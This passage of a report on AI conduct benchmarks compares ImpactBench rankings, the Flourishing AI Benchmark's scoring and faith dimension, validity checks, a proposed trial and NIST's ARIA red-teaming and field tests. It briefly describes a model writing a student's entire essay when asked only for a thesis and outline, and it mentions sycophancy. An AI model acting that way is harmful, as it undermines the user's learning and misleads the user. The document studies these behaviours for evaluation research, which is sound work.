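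The experts often disagreed with each other too. Pairs of reviewers chose the same rating (pass, borderline or fail) only 44% of the time when judging whether a model had supported a learner's own efforts. A more accurate judge can't solve this, because there is no agreed answer for it to match.

A judge's random mistakes bring models' scores closer together but usually don't change their order. Suppose the judge is wrong in one conversation in six. A model that really passes 80% of the time will score 70% (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6), and one that passes 60% of the time will score 57%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the better model still scores higher.

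Biased mistakes are more serious. Luna was one of the ten models in the test and came second, just behind Terra, another GPT-5.6 model. They may have ranked highest because they behaved best. The team could check for bias by having a judge from another company score the same conversations.

### How firm the ranking is

The ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it (95% interval 66.2% to 71.0%) and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that (50.4% to 55.6%). The two figures cover different behaviours, so they don't show that avoiding harm is harder than helping. The models did worst on learning and skills, passing 45.9% of tests for desirable behaviour and 16.3% of tests for harmful behaviour. In one conversation, a student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline, and it eventually wrote the entire essay.

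The table shows each model's pass rates. The last column gives each benchmark the same weight, however many metrics it has.

| Model | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
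| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

On avoiding harm, the models fall into three groups under either weighting, with gaps of about 8 to 13 points between them: the first five, then Gemini and Qwen, then the last three. The order within a group is much less certain. For example, Luna drops from second to fourth when the benchmarks have equal weight.

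The team published a detailed comparison for only one pair, Terra and Luna. Terra's lead on desirable behaviour was 0.2 points, with an interval from 1.3 points behind to 1.7 ahead, and it disappeared if the team left out either of two large benchmarks. Terra's lead on avoiding harm was 2.1 points (0.4 to 3.8), and it remained whichever single benchmark the team left out. These intervals account for the choice of metrics, but not for variation from rerunning the conversations or using another judge.

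Benchmarks with more metrics have more influence on the main scores. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 harmful behaviours (52%), while the one on emotional dependence supplies 12. Every conversation also counts equally, so a failure over a pet name lowers a model's score as much as a failure over a suicide risk.

The overall ranking can be a poor guide for someone with a particular use in mind. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten on desirable behaviour but first on the benchmark for creative work, with 90.6%. On financial advice, the ranking for desirable behaviour was roughly the reverse of the ranking on everything else.

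One set of results looks like a fault in the test. In a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every conversation for the seven harmful behaviours, a total of 420 failures. The team says it needs to check the criteria and verdicts before attributing the failures to the models.

### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

ImpactBench adds up passes, so good conduct in one area can compensate for bad conduct in another. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scoring rule for its Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

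About 69% of the questions have a set answer, such as which hormone links obesity to womb cancer. The rest ask for advice, and AI judges score the replies with a list of 25 yes-or-no questions. A reply can earn up to 12 points for matching the principles of a dimension, 2 for exceptional compassion and a quarter point for being concise. It loses 100 points if it promotes harmful behaviour. Judges for other dimensions also score a reply if they consider it relevant, so advice about retirement savings can earn a relationships score if it mentions talking to family.

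Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of its three parts (set answers, advice, and advice on other dimensions), and the total is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions. To find a geometric mean of *n* scores, multiply them together and take the *n*th root. Suppose two models have these scores on three dimensions:

| | Health | Finances | Relationships | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
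|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 62 |
| Model 2 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Model 1 has the higher ordinary average but the lower geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. The geometric mean would be zero if the score on any dimension were zero. It is the ρ = 0 setting of the welfare function described earlier, applied to parts of one life instead of to different people.

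Which mean is better depends on how people use the model. Someone who brings all her problems to one assistant can't offset bad advice about her marriage with good advice about her pension, so the geometric mean makes sense for her. For someone who only wants help with money, the finances score is more useful than either mean.

OpenAI's o3, now a very old model, scored highest, with 72. Its dimension scores ranged from 88 for finances to 43 for faith. One of the judges was another OpenAI model, and Hilliard and colleagues describe the research as mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family.

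The two benchmarks can also have conflicting standards for good conduct. In the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a reply earns a point for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with a dimension. In ImpactBench, a model can fail for pressing a decision on the user. A reply such as "Turn down this offer" might therefore earn a point on the first and count against the model on the second, and better judging or averaging would not settle which standard is right.

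### Who put faith on the list

Six of the seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability because it helps sustain the others. He treats a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like work or education, but not as one of its main components.

Hilliard and colleagues added faith to six other goods. Most of them worked at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, and some contributors came from Biblica, a Bible publisher. They cite the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, as finding that people with an active church life tend to flourish more in other ways. Even if church life causes this, the finding supports faith only as a means to the other six goods, and the scores for those goods would already include the benefit. They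 also argue, more convincingly, that many religious people see communion with God as central to a good life. A list without faith leaves out what matters most to those people, but including it could lower a model's score for advice that suits an atheist well.

Recalculating the published scores without faith raises o3 from 72 to 78. The top three models stay in the same order, because every model did badly on faith, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet loses its one-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

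The choice matters more to developers who want to raise their score, because it gives them a strong incentive to make their models more religious. Ten more points on faith would raise o3's total by about 2.2, while ten more on finances would raise it by 1.1, since a geometric mean rises most when the weakest dimension improves.

A later version handles the disagreement more openly. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes an edition that scores models by an explicitly Christian account of a good life, alongside the general edition for people of many faiths and values. Readers can compare the same models by whichever standard they accept. Both editions still test only single replies.

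### What would make a score valid

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions in tests of "alignment" were often contested because the tests measured things like "harmlessness" that people define in different ways. Only 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. The reviewers recommend stating a definition, saying what it leaves out, and scoring its parts separately. ImpactBench does better than most benchmarks by these standards because it publishes its metrics and reports results for each area.

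*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check a test against other tests. Tests of the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other things (discriminant validity).

ImpactBench has some convergent validity. The team correlated each benchmark's ranking of the ten models with the ranking on all the others, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The median correlation was 0.73 for desirable behaviour and 0.80 for avoiding harm. But such broad agreement is a problem for discriminant validity. If tests of legal advice, bias and emotional support all rank models similarly, they may partly be measuring general ability, or how well a model predicts what an examiner wants.

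Neither check involves any users. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts what happens later. For a conduct benchmark, that means whether people who use higher-scoring models end up better off. The ImpactBench paper leaves this question to future research, and Hilliard and colleagues say that answering it would require following people over time.

Some trials already support individual behaviours. The Turkish school experiment supported giving students hints rather than answers, so models' low scores on learning deserve attention, and Ibrahim and colleagues' trial gave some reason to avoid sycophancy. But these findings don't validate a total score that combines hundreds of behaviours, most of which nobody has tested this way. The total is a surrogate for people's outcomes and needs to be checked like any other surrogate.

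### A study that would test the link

Researchers could check the total by randomly assigning people to AI systems with different conduct scores. Two systems would not be enough, because the higher scorer might also be faster, more accurate or more pleasant to use, and any of these could explain a better result. A more convincing study might go like this:

1. Choose 12 systems with scores spread evenly from low to high, and score the finished products.
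2. Randomly assign 1,000 adults to each system for six months, and another 1,000 to no assistant.
3. Measure outcomes that match the parts of the score, such as a test taken without AI for learning, and loneliness and friends' own ratings for relationships.
4. Check whether systems with higher scores have better outcomes, and whether the conduct score predicts them better than accuracy tests or user ratings do.
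5. Use the result to predict outcomes for several new systems, then test those predictions.

If the systems differed only in conduct, 12,000 users would be enough to estimate the difference between the lowest- and highest-scoring systems to within about 0.06 standard deviations. A true difference of 0.1, the size of the effect on loneliness in the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, would probably show up. In practice the systems would also differ in other ways. That adds uncertainty that more users can't remove, so extra money would often be better spent on including more systems.

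The matching outcomes in the third step are a check on discriminant validity. A system's score for emotional dependence should predict its users' loneliness better than their exam results. If every part of the score predicted every outcome equally well, that would suggest that the parts all measured one general quality and that scoring them separately added little. The group with no assistant would show whether using even the best-scoring systems was better than using none.

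The study should include only products that people already use and exclude people in crisis. It therefore couldn't validate the scores for how a model handles suicidal users. For those scores, researchers would still have to rely on clinical judgement and reports of real incidents.

A cheaper first step would be to reuse finished trials. Researchers could run ImpactBench's judge on the saved conversations, with participants' consent, and check whether the randomly assigned groups whose models scored higher on conduct also had better outcomes. Each trial has only a few groups, so they would need to combine many trials.

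### Between simulation and trial

Other methods have real people use an AI system but don't follow them for months. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people work remotely on realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The sandbox is part of FRAME, a project based at Virginia State University.

Participants can use the AI however they like, ignore it or give up on it, and then they describe what they did and where they got stuck. Researchers also run a scripted chatbot session on the same scenarios without participants. Human reviewers and an AI judge both sort the two sets of conversations by the same criteria, so researchers can see what the automated test missed. This could reveal the kind of gap between models and their users that the British medical trial found.

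The sandbox would still not be a trial of outcomes. It would use stand-in tasks for anything risky, rely heavily on people's own reports, and depend on sponsors who help design the scenarios. Schwartz and Waters plan repeated rounds to look for slower changes, such as growing reliance on AI. In March 2026 the project was still developing the sandbox.

A US government programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), has got further. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it in spring 2024, according to its *AI Evaluations* (2024). The pilot tested seven applications from five organisations. NIST (2025) describes three kinds of test: scripted prompts, red teaming by people who try to make the application break its rules, and field testing by people who use it normally. The tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones. For example, revealing the ending of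 a television series stood in for revealing private or dangerous information.

Annotators assessed 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The report gives three examples:

| Task | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
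| Avoiding TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each row is a different application, so NIST warns against comparing rows. Within a row, the kind of test made a large difference. The meal planner looked much riskier with scripted prompts than with ordinary users, while the TV application looked safer with scripted prompts. The TV task had only three scripted prompts and the meal task eight, so these differences may reflect the particular prompts. In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three results, which is stricter than either kind of mean.

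The pilot's questionnaire asked people how accurate the information seemed and how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but not whether they cooked it or whether it made anyone ill. ARIA is not a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so a company can't use it to show that its product is approved.

In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. It has also drafted a broader framework called TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals and risks. NIST (2026) set 6 October as the deadline for public comments on the draft.

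Organisations can also learn from their own use of AI. Ho and colleagues report that US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it, and must monitor it afterwards. The researchers argue for combining pilots with randomised trials. An agency introducing an assistant office by office could choose the order at random and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. This would show how the assistant affected staff and the people they serve, and whether the conduct scores the agency saw before buying had predicted those effects.
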